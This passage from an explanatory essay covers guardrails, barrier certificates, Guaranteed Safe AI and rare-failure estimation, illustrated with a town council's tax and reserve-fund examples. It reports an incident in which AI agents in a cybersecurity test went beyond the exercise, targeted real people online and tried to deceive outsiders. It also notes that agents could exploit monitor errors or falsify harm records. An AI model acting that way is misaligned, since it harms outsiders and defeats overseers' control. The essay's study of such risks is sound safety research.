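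The filter estimates the best possible score, but it only needs to show that some policy can stay above the floor, and one example is enough. The council could specify a cautious fallback policy, such as a rate of 20 per cent every year. For each rate under consideration, it would simulate one year at that rate followed by a hundred years of the fallback. With 185 runs per rate, the chance that either average overstates the fallback's score by 1 or more is below 5 per cent. A rate passes if its average is at least 6, or about 6.25 if the model has a divergence of 0.00001.

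This takes about 37,000 simulated years in total, which is easy to simulate. But the test also blocks some safe rates, after which the fallback does badly but a better policy would do well. Berdoz and Wattenhofer don't consider this variant, which averages over one policy's trajectories instead of comparing with the best policy.

### A good future that nobody chooses

The filter guarantees that a good future remains possible, but the black-box policy may never choose it. Suppose one of the two rates always gives welfare of 0.8 and the other 0.1, and neither has any lasting effect. Whatever the council does this year, it could still score 8 from next year on, so both rates are safe every year. The filter therefore never blocks a policy that always picks the worse rate, even though that policy scores 1, far below the floor of 5.

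The floor also applies to an average over next year's states. A gamble with a 55 per cent chance of perfect welfare for ever and a 45 per cent chance of none for ever has a Q* of 5.5, so a filter with a negligible margin would let it through. A resident who fears ruin would want a different condition that limits the probability of landing in a destructive state.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest that their method could fully remove the brittleness of a black-box policy, because δ can be as small as one likes. But δ applies to each decision separately. With one decision a year and δ at 0.05, the filter could be expected to fail up to five times in a century. The council can set δ to 0.0005 to keep the risk of any failure in a hundred years below 5 per cent. As with the near-best policy, the extra confidence requires very few additional resources.

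### When no action passes

If the filter removes every action, the policy stops operating. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that in this case the society is, with high probability, not in a destructive state. Their definition doesn't support this, because each earlier decision only had to leave good options on average, and the town may have been unlucky. It may also have already been in a destructive state when the filter was switched on.

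A town that is still above the floor may also have no safe action left. If its best possible score is 5.2 and the best policy collects a full point of that next year, the score from then on is (5.2 − 1)/0.9 = 4.67, which is below the floor. The filter correctly rejects every rate, but one of them will still apply.

A robot arm can often stop without causing harm, but a government that stops deciding still has a policy, which is whatever happens by default: last year's tax rate stays in force, a budget lapses, or the tankers stay at the reservoir during a drought. In the model, "no action" isn't defined, because every transition requires an action. The sensible remedy is to add the default to the list of actions and test it like the others. The default may fail the test too, and then someone, perhaps a human council, has to choose the least bad option.

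Two papers on language models show that some such trade-off is unavoidable in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. It uses the same kind of argument as Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can be both sound and complete when the danger lies in a program's behaviour. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a given output breaks the rules.

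These results don't apply to a filter on two tax rates, because it has a short list of actions and tolerates errors. Its added margin makes it incomplete by design. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also warns that a guardrail that stops every unsafe output can create risk through what it excludes. This risk applies to a council that can't raise taxes in a crisis.

### Several world models instead of one

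The margin requires a limit on the world model's error, and nobody can measure that error exactly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from many candidate models, or theories, and assumes only that one of them is true, without knowing which. Always relying on the theory that predicts the most danger would ensure that danger is never underestimated, but it would forbid nearly everything. The paper therefore excludes theories that fit the data too badly.

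Each theory begins with a *prior* probability. After every observation, its probability is multiplied by the chance it gave to what happened, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This gives its *posterior* probability. Suppose the council is considering a tax rise and counts it as harm if the town's largest employer leaves. It has four theories, which all began with a prior of 0.25:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior as a share of all theories at least as likely |
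|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The average over the four theories, weighted by their posteriors, is 0.07. This is a reasonable estimate but not a bound, since C or D may be true. The bound is the highest probability of harm among the theories whose share in the last column is at least some number α (unrelated to the margin above).

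The proof relies on the fact that data seldom make the true theory look very implausible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the process runs. So if α is below this product, the true theory stays in the set. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. All four theories then remain and the bound is 0.90. With α at 0.05, D drops out and the bound falls to 0.40, but the guaranteed confidence is just under 80 per cent. If more data lowered D's posterior to 0.01, the council could get the 0.40 bound with 95 per cent confidence.

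Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for observations that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, which here is C. The bound is valid once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough. A government's records aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution, because each decision changes what the council observes later.

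The bound is guaranteed only if the true theory has a positive prior. If none of the council's theories includes the possibility that firms coordinate their departure, the bound can be wrong no matter how much data the council collects. Adding more theories helps guard against this but makes each prior smaller. With a thousand theories given equal priors, α has to be below 0.00005, and at that level even a very implausible theory can be enough to block an action.

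### The exploding bandit

The experiment in the 2024 paper is a game with ten possible actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features count, and an action's average reward is the number of its features that count. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes" and ends. The limit is roughly the expected average reward of the best action, so seeking high rewards is dangerous by design. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and a game lasts at most 25 steps.

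Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each of several guardrails, which blocked any action whose estimated probability of harm was above a limit C. For comparison, they gave one guardrail the true theory. With α close to 0, the new bound rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the simple weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

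A 95 per cent guarantee in this game would require α to be below about 0.05/1,024, which is at the cautious end of the range. The guardrails that were useful therefore had no meaningful guarantee. When α was large, the bound was also usually too low for the actions that mattered most, those with a true probability of harm of 0.5.

Even the cheating guardrail often let the player die when C was 0.1. If every step carries a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93 per cent. For a council, a limit of 1 per cent a year would still allow a 39 per cent chance of harm over fifty years. To keep the risk of a whole trajectory acceptable, the bound on each action must be far smaller than the risk that people would accept overall.

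The experiment had only 1,024 theories, few enough to list, but nobody can list every theory of a society. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the posteriors, though they concede that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posteriors. They also ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions hasn't learned to exploit errors in the networks' estimates.

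An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts poverty and another predicts the official poverty figure. As long as the statistics are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. A small enough α probably keeps both in the set, and the guardrail can then block a first attempt to falsify the figures, provided that falsification counts as harm under the theory that predicts poverty itself.

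### Comparing harm with the harm of abstaining

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls ordinary safety tests spot checks and argues for assessing each answer or action as it comes up. This requires trusting the program that makes the assessment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), written largely at Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, addresses that problem. It proposes a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its predictions.

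Their guardrail also improves on the rule that blocked every action in a crisis. It compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from abstaining, and withholds an answer only if the ratio is too high. (The paper states this as a difference of logarithms.) Suppose the limit is a ratio of 2. In a drought, sending the tankers out might carry a 60 per cent risk of serious harm, and keeping them at the reservoir a 50 per cent risk. The odds are 1.5 and 1, which gives a ratio of 1.5, so the guardrail lets the tankers leave. In a normal year, a drastic tax change might carry a 5 per cent risk, against 0.1 per cent for leaving the rate alone. The ratio of the odds is about 53, so the guardrail blocks the change. A fixed limit of 10 per cent on the risk of harm would have blocked the tankers and allowed the tax change.

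The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. This probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because causing a complicated harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them. They don't measure either number, and they give requirements for preparing the training data but no finished procedure. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

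The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse or honest mistakes. It defines harm by what can be foreseen from the available data, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether those data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. If a council wanted to try a tax rate no town has ever charged, even an honest predictor would have very little evidence to use.

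## Proving a property of every trajectory without listing them

A town keeps a public reserve fund that must never fall below 100. Every year the fund receives between 30 and 60, in whole units, and the council has to set its spending before it knows the amount. It spends 50 or the size of the fund minus 70, whichever is less. If the fund holds x, and x is at least 100, the council spends at most x − 70 and the fund receives at least 30, so a year later it holds at least x − (x − 70) + 30 = 100. No single year can therefore take the fund from a permitted state to a forbidden one, so if it starts at 100 or more, it never falls below 100.

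There are about 3.7 × 10⁷⁴ possible sequences of receipts over fifty years, and one line of algebra covers them all, however improbable. The argument uses only the limit on spending, so it would still hold if an AI agent that nobody understands chose how much to spend, as long as something enforced the limit.

### Inductive invariants

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no forbidden state, and has no transition leading out of it. Here, the invariant is the set of states in which the fund holds at least 100. Each condition concerns only single states or single transitions, but together they guarantee that no trajectory of any length reaches a forbidden state.

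A property can hold on every trajectory without being inductive. Suppose the council has to fix each budget a year earlier, so that a state consists of the fund x and the budget c for the coming year. The council sets the following year's budget at 50 or x − c − 40, whichever is less. From a state with x = 100 and c = 50, low receipts would take the fund to 80, so "x is at least 100" isn't inductive. But the town never reaches that state if its first budget is at most x − 70. The proof works once we add this limit to the invariant, making it "x is at least 100 and c is at most x − 70". The fund then ends the year with at least x + 30 − c, which is at least 100. The new budget is at most x − c − 40, so it is again at most the new fund minus 70.

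If ruin is unreachable, an inductive invariant exists, because the set of all reachable states is one. Finding one with a short description is hard, and no method can succeed for every program, because the problem is undecidable. For a town described by yes-or-no facts, deciding whether ruin is reachable is PSPACE-complete, as is scoring a plan with loops. Checking a proposed invariant only requires looking for a transition that leaves it, which is a satisfiability problem, and existing solvers handle many large instances.

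### When ruin is always possible

An invariant cannot rule out failure when bad luck alone can cause it. Suppose the fund now gains 10 in a good year and loses 10 in a bad one, and each year is good with probability 0.6. Eleven bad years in a row would take the fund from 200 to 90, so the council can only ask how likely the fund is to ever fall below 100.

Let B be a function that gives each state a number. It is never negative, it is at least 1 on every forbidden state, and from any permitted state it doesn't rise on average in the next step. Then, for a starting state s₀,

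$$P(\text{the trajectory ever reaches a forbidden state})\leq B(s_0)$$

To see why, suppose every trajectory stops when it first reaches a forbidden state. The average of B over all trajectories then starts at B(s₀) and never rises. B is at least 1 for trajectories that have reached a forbidden state and at least 0 for the rest, so the average is at least the fraction that have reached one. That fraction is therefore at most B(s₀), however many years have passed.

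For the fund, a suitable function is

$$B(x)=\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{(x-90)/10}$$

It equals 1 at 90. A good year multiplies it by 2/3 and a bad year by 3/2, so on average it is multiplied by 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1 each year and doesn't rise.

| Starting fund | Probability of ever falling below 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | at most 0.67 |
| 150 | at most 0.088 |
| 200 | at most 0.012 |
| 250 | at most 0.0015 |

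The bounds are exact in this simple case, but in general they can be very loose. For example, the function that equals 1 everywhere also meets the conditions but proves nothing.

A similar test gives bounds on expected discounted welfare. Suppose we guess a score V(s) for every state s, and each V(s) is no higher than the average of W(s′) + γV(s′) over next year's states s′. The true score is then at least V(s), because applying the inequality repeatedly replaces the guesses with actual welfare, one year at a time, while discounting shrinks the guessed part that remains. In the earlier example of a town with a solvent or insolvent treasury, guesses of 7.1 and 6.8 pass the test because the averages are 7.113 and 6.805, respectively. Reversing the inequality and requiring it for every action gives an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. A short proof can therefore, in principle, also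 limit a system's shortfall, if somebody finds a function close enough to the true score.

### Finding certificates for neural networks

Control engineers call functions like B *barrier certificates* and call policies *controllers*. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites a framework by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas that covers both the worst case and chance events. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), engineers typically found certificates for safe controllers by optimising polynomials, and more recent work trains neural networks as certificates. The controller may also be a neural network.

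The usual search alternates between training and checking. A program draws sample states, and training adjusts the certificate until it meets the conditions on all of them. The certificate could still fail between samples, so a separate verifier looks for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and trains again. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) notes that methods relying on training alone often give no formal guarantee or are too conservative.

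The check is hard because it has to cover infinitely many states. One method divides the state space into cells and calculates limits on what can happen anywhere in each. Suppose the council of the first example spends 50 or x − 71, whichever is less, which leaves a margin of 1. When the fund is between 100 and 110, spending is at most 39. If a program treats the fund and the spending separately, it calculates a minimum of 100 + 30 − 39 = 91, although the fund never falls below 101. With cells of width 1, the calculated minimum is 100 and the check succeeds. This takes 21 cells between 100 and 121, and a single calculation covers everything above. Five connected funds would need 21⁵ cells, about 4 million, and ten would need about 17 trillion. The original rule has no margin, so the check would fail however narrow the cells were.

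*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) checks the certificate during training. It calculates with *zonotopes*, shapes that can represent how quantities vary together, such as spending rising with the fund. If the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid without further checking. The paper reports that the computation grows only polynomially and that the method outperforms earlier ones on most benchmarks, particularly in high dimensions. But training isn't guaranteed to reach zero error, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

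Network size is a second obstacle. Many networks consist of units that either pass on their input or output zero. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of these two states, and an exact solver may have to examine a large share of them. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* therefore says that these solvers scale poorly to deep networks. It adds that most methods assume full knowledge of how the system behaves, which no government has.

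*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) indicates roughly how large a system can be certified. It reports certificates for randomly disturbed systems with three to five continuous variables, where a method from 2025 found none. It also reports tests in which a controller and a certificate were learned together, for systems that included a two-variable pendulum and the three-variable Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Its results table has a code for runs that stopped because the list of cells no longer fit in the computer's memory. Even the drought example, with four villages and one tanker, needs six variables.

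### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such guarantees to advanced AI systems. They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence, because testers may overlook serious failures. Their example is ChatGPT, which testers examined for months before its release and whose safeguards users circumvented within a day. Their alternative has three parts, each with a scale of rigour:

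| Part | In the example of the fund | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | receipts are between 30 and 60 a year | no model | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | the fund never falls below 100 | no specification | everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | the proof for a single year | no quantitative guarantee | a sound bound with a proof that people can read |

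The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, as B provides. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people should ideally decide the acceptable risk through collective deliberation.

A few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, so an AI system could do the laborious search for one without anyone having to trust it. Dividing a large proof into parts can keep it manageable. For example, if one fund pays into another, the proof for the second fund can assume that it receives at least 30 a year, and the proof for the first can show that it always pays at least that much. Each proof then deals with one fund, and the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of funds.

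### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a £59 million programme, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with him, directs it. In an early call for proposals, archived on its *Funded projects* page, ARIA asked for ways to write specifications about state trajectories and to prove that the outputs of neural networks meet them.

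The programme has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she published in May 2026, Ammann writes that the original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical parts of the economy under mathematical guarantees. The aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

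ARIA also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme would probably have selected no team for the training work, because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, while the first round of physical applications continues to its scheduled end. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

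Cybersecurity suits the method because software is already a formal object. Ammann cites an operating-system core called seL4, whose proofs held up when attackers tested it on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She lists water operations and macroeconomic modelling among possible later applications. For such scientific models, she writes, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof about a tax policy might then show that the model's parts are consistent with each other, but not that the economy works that way.

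### A proof about a model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that this gap is fundamental. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of that risk. Self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

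A correct proof can still understate the risk if its model is wrong. In the reserve fund example, the certificate limits the risk of ever falling below 100 to 1.2 per cent for a fund that starts at 200, assuming that good years have a probability of 0.6. If the true probability is 0.55, the risk is 11 per cent. If it is 0.5, the fund is certain to fall below 100 eventually.

Proponents reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes two ways to do this. The first is to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. If that happens with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a specification proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001 and one step per year, this lower bound is 95 per cent over fifty years and 37 per cent over a thousand. It approaches zero as the number of years grows, so it gives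 no useful guarantee about all future time. The second is to replace exact probabilities with ranges. If the council knows only that the probability of a good year is at least 0.55, it can use 9/11 instead of 2/3 in the formula for B. The resulting bound of 11 per cent is valid even if the probability changes from year to year within the range. If the range includes 0.5, the only valid bound is 100 per cent.

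Martinez Suñe, now ARIA's science and technology lead for the programme, objects that Dickson misdescribes the approach, which doesn't depend on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann adds that a model can be correct without being exact. If the temperature is 20 degrees, a model that implies only that it is below 50 is correct. She calls a model *sound* if everything it implies is true, and a safety proof only requires its model to be sound.

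Dickson's hardest case is deciding whether a new virus is dangerous. He thinks this would require simulating a whole human body for years, but in 2022 researchers could simulate only one very simple cell for twenty minutes. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus is harmless, whatever else is true of the body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such proofs are anywhere near possible in biology, because nobody knows what much of human RNA does.

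Caution has a similar drawback in government. In the earlier town, where investors would build a mill only if they trusted the council not to raise taxes, a sound model could allow for either decision by the investors. The council would not have to predict their choice, but it could guarantee only the welfare of a town without a mill, which was 0.4. If a model allows for everything that people might do, its guarantee may be too weak to be useful. One critic who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this complaint in a comment on Ammann's article. He finds it laughable to claim that sound models can yield substantive guarantees.

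Even a system with a guarantee is worth monitoring while it runs, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring tests the model. He therefore goes too far when he also says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. When the data contradict the model, a simpler backup controller can take over. But monitoring works only if enough data arrive before the harm occurs. A self-driving car can compare thousands of measurements with its model every minute, whereas the reserve fund provides one a year. To distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, the council would need about 265 years of records. If the true probability were 0.5, a fund that started at 200 would have about an even chance of having fallen below 100 by then.

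Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields that are well understood scientifically and not dominated by chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. She thinks it suits problems that depend on individual people's actions less well, unless those actions average out. By this standard, a council could prove a good deal about its own accounts but very little about how residents will respond to a tax.

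### Deciding what to forbid

Even with a perfect model, someone still has to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary circumstances but stop matching it when a capable system optimises for it. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't fully solve this, because most sources of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

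Ammann replies that the approach doesn't need a complete account of human values, only a description of the states to avoid in a particular setting. "The fund never falls below 100" is much easier to agree on than a definition of good government. Proponents also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need some specification too, and that outsiders can inspect an explicit one and object to it.

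Bad policies can also satisfy such a narrow specification. A council that closed the hospital and spent nothing would keep the fund above 100 for ever. The residents could add a second requirement, that spending never falls below 30, and the original rule meets this too. But if they required at least 40 a year, no rule could meet both requirements, because a long enough run of years with receipts of 30 would exhaust any fund. This proof is as short as the first one, and the residents would then have to decide which requirement to relax.

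## Estimating how often AI agents fail from sampled runs

Nobody has a sound model of everything an AI agent could do on the open internet, so the kind of proof that the council can give for its reserve fund is not possible for such an agent. Instead, testers run the agent many times and count the failures. Each run, called a rollout, is one sample from all the trajectories the agent could produce in that test.

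### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the most advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it ran agents based on seven models through a hard cybersecurity exercise in simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes ten runs in which an agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. It lists 19 such actions, most of them part of one agent's sustained attempt to deceive outsiders. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

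Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. The *Wilson interval* shows how far chance could have moved this figure. It contains every true rate p that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\leq 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of runs. Here it extends from 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the models differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
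|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The overall rate of 8.2 per cent therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, we would expect about 26 such runs instead of ten.

The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would be 3 to 21 per cent.

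These rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, although agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The ten runs do disprove any guarantee that these agents never act this way.

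### No failures in 20,000 runs

Suppose another agent completes 20,000 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 1.5 in 10,000. So with 95 per cent confidence, the rate is no higher than that. But at that rate, the agent would still fail about 1,500 times in ten million uses.

In general, n runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take about 30 million runs, all of them free of failures. (Hoeffding's inequality is even less helpful here. It would give a limit of about 0.9 per cent after 20,000 runs, because it makes no use of the fact that rare failures produce little variation.)

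An average score can hide failures like these even when it is exactly right. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1. Agent A always scores 0.90, while agent B scores 0.91 except in one run in 10,000, which ends in disaster and scores 0. B's average is 0.9099, so B ranks higher, although it would cause about a thousand disasters in ten million uses. A would rank higher only if a disaster scored below about −99, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 0, such as the utilities from 0 to 1 in the earlier examples of the council.

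Sampling adds to the problem because 5,000 runs of B have a 61 per cent chance of including no disaster, in which case B's measured average is 0.91.

### Rejecting policies by their worst outcomes

A council could instead set limits on the worst outcomes and compare averages only among the policies that meet them. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, a preprint from January, proposes this for AI systems in general. Each rollout first draws a possible world and a possible set of values, for example how much weight the institution gives to one aim against another. It then follows the policy through that world and scores the trajectory by those values. A policy is *admissible* if

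$$\hat p_{\mathrm{viol}}\leq\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\leq\kappa$$

The first quantity is the share of rollouts that violate a constraint. The second, *conditional value at risk*, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of rollouts, such as the worst 5 per cent. The institution chooses the limits ε and κ. Duffey says these limits are not moral facts, and notes that a small change in one can change which policies are admissible.

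The worked example has 20 steps. At each step, a normal world turns adverse with probability 0.02 and then stays adverse. A bold policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious policy earns 1. Both lose 2 per adverse step, and the bold policy loses another 10 when the world first turns adverse. A total of −40 or less violates the constraint. With 200,000 rollouts for each policy, Duffey reports the following:

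| | Bold policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 8.753 | 8.874 |
| Violations | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5 per cent | 47.4 | 37.6 |

The example names no limits, but any ε between 2.1 and 7.6 per cent would exclude the bold policy and admit the cautious one.

Sampling was unnecessary here too. The world can turn adverse at any one of the 20 steps or not at all, so each policy has only 21 possible trajectories. Summing over them, weighted by probability, gives exact averages of 8.80 and 8.86 and violation rates of 7.8 and 2 per cent, which agree with the simulation.

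The limits don't change the choice here, because the cautious policy also has the higher average. They do change it in Duffey's second example, in which an agent can act, refer the decision to a human or abort. Acting alone has the higher average but breaks the limits, so the method selects a policy that refers uncertain cases to a human. The paper gives no numbers for this result.

A small change in reward would reverse the choice, though. If the bold policy earned 1.25 per normal step instead of 1.2, its exact average would rise to 9.61, and the average would favour it. It would still violate the constraint in 7.8 per cent of trajectories, so a limit of 5 per cent would exclude it. The arithmetic is sound, but the paper contains no evidence about how often the choice would reverse for real agents. Its worked example also keeps the values fixed, so it doesn't test how the method handles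 uncertain values.

Limits on rare outcomes are also harder to check than limits on averages, because fewer runs bear on them. The worst 5 per cent of 122 runs, for example, is about six runs. An agent with no violations in 20,000 runs has an estimated violation rate of 0, but its true rate could be 1.5 in 10,000, so it matters whether the institution applies its limit to the estimate or to the upper end of the interval. Duffey allows either, as long as the institution declares which it uses.

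### Making failures more common on purpose

Testers can find failures faster by trying to provoke them, for instance with adversarial prompts. But as Duffey points out, finding failures doesn't show that they are likely. *Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the sample, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this.

Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt to estimate the probability of rare language model outputs. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Wu and Hilton estimated how likely a model was to produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) in response to prompts from an artificial distribution. The model always gave its most probable answer, so only the choice of prompt was random.

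Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study how a model's answers to the same prompt vary. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

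To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, they alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often. They draw answers x₁ to xₖ from the altered model and compute

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here p is the probability of an answer under the original model, q is its probability under the altered one, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of these answers is a thousand times less likely under the original model. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none were harmful.

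In their tests, importance sampling matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison can't confirm much smaller estimates, because the benchmark used only 10,000 ordinary samples. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples contain no harmful answer 37 per cent of the time. They left out requests whose benchmark samples contained no harmful answer.

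The method requires that the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the two models or by switching to the original partway through an answer. But if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer, a small sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers seldom have for commercial models, and it relies on another model to classify answers as harmful.

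Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of severe results using only prompts and answers. They draw random prompts, keep those with the most severe results (for example, the top tenth), and generate variations whose results are at least as severe. They then repeat the process with a stricter threshold. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the final prompts pass the target threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

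Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write far too much. They warn against reading the results as estimates of how often this happens in real use, because the prompts were random strings of tokens generated with the help of another model, unlike what most people write to a chatbot.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

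Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Q(n) is the value that this probability exceeds for only one query in n. They assume that −ln Q(n) is a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

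Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability Q above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. The values of −ln Q at these thresholds are 9.21 and 6.91, so the method multiplies −ln Q by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in queries. Two more increases give 5.18 and 3.89, or failure probabilities of 0.0056 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.021 for the worst in 100,000. So from 1,000 queries that almost never fail, the method predicts that 100,000 would include one that fails about 2 per cent of the time.

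Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten queries with the highest probabilities, so the forecast depends on very few queries. In the example, halving the second value from 0.001 to 0.0005 would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.021 to 0.006.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, with forecasts fitted on up to 1,000 queries and checked against 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so the errors were small in absolute terms.

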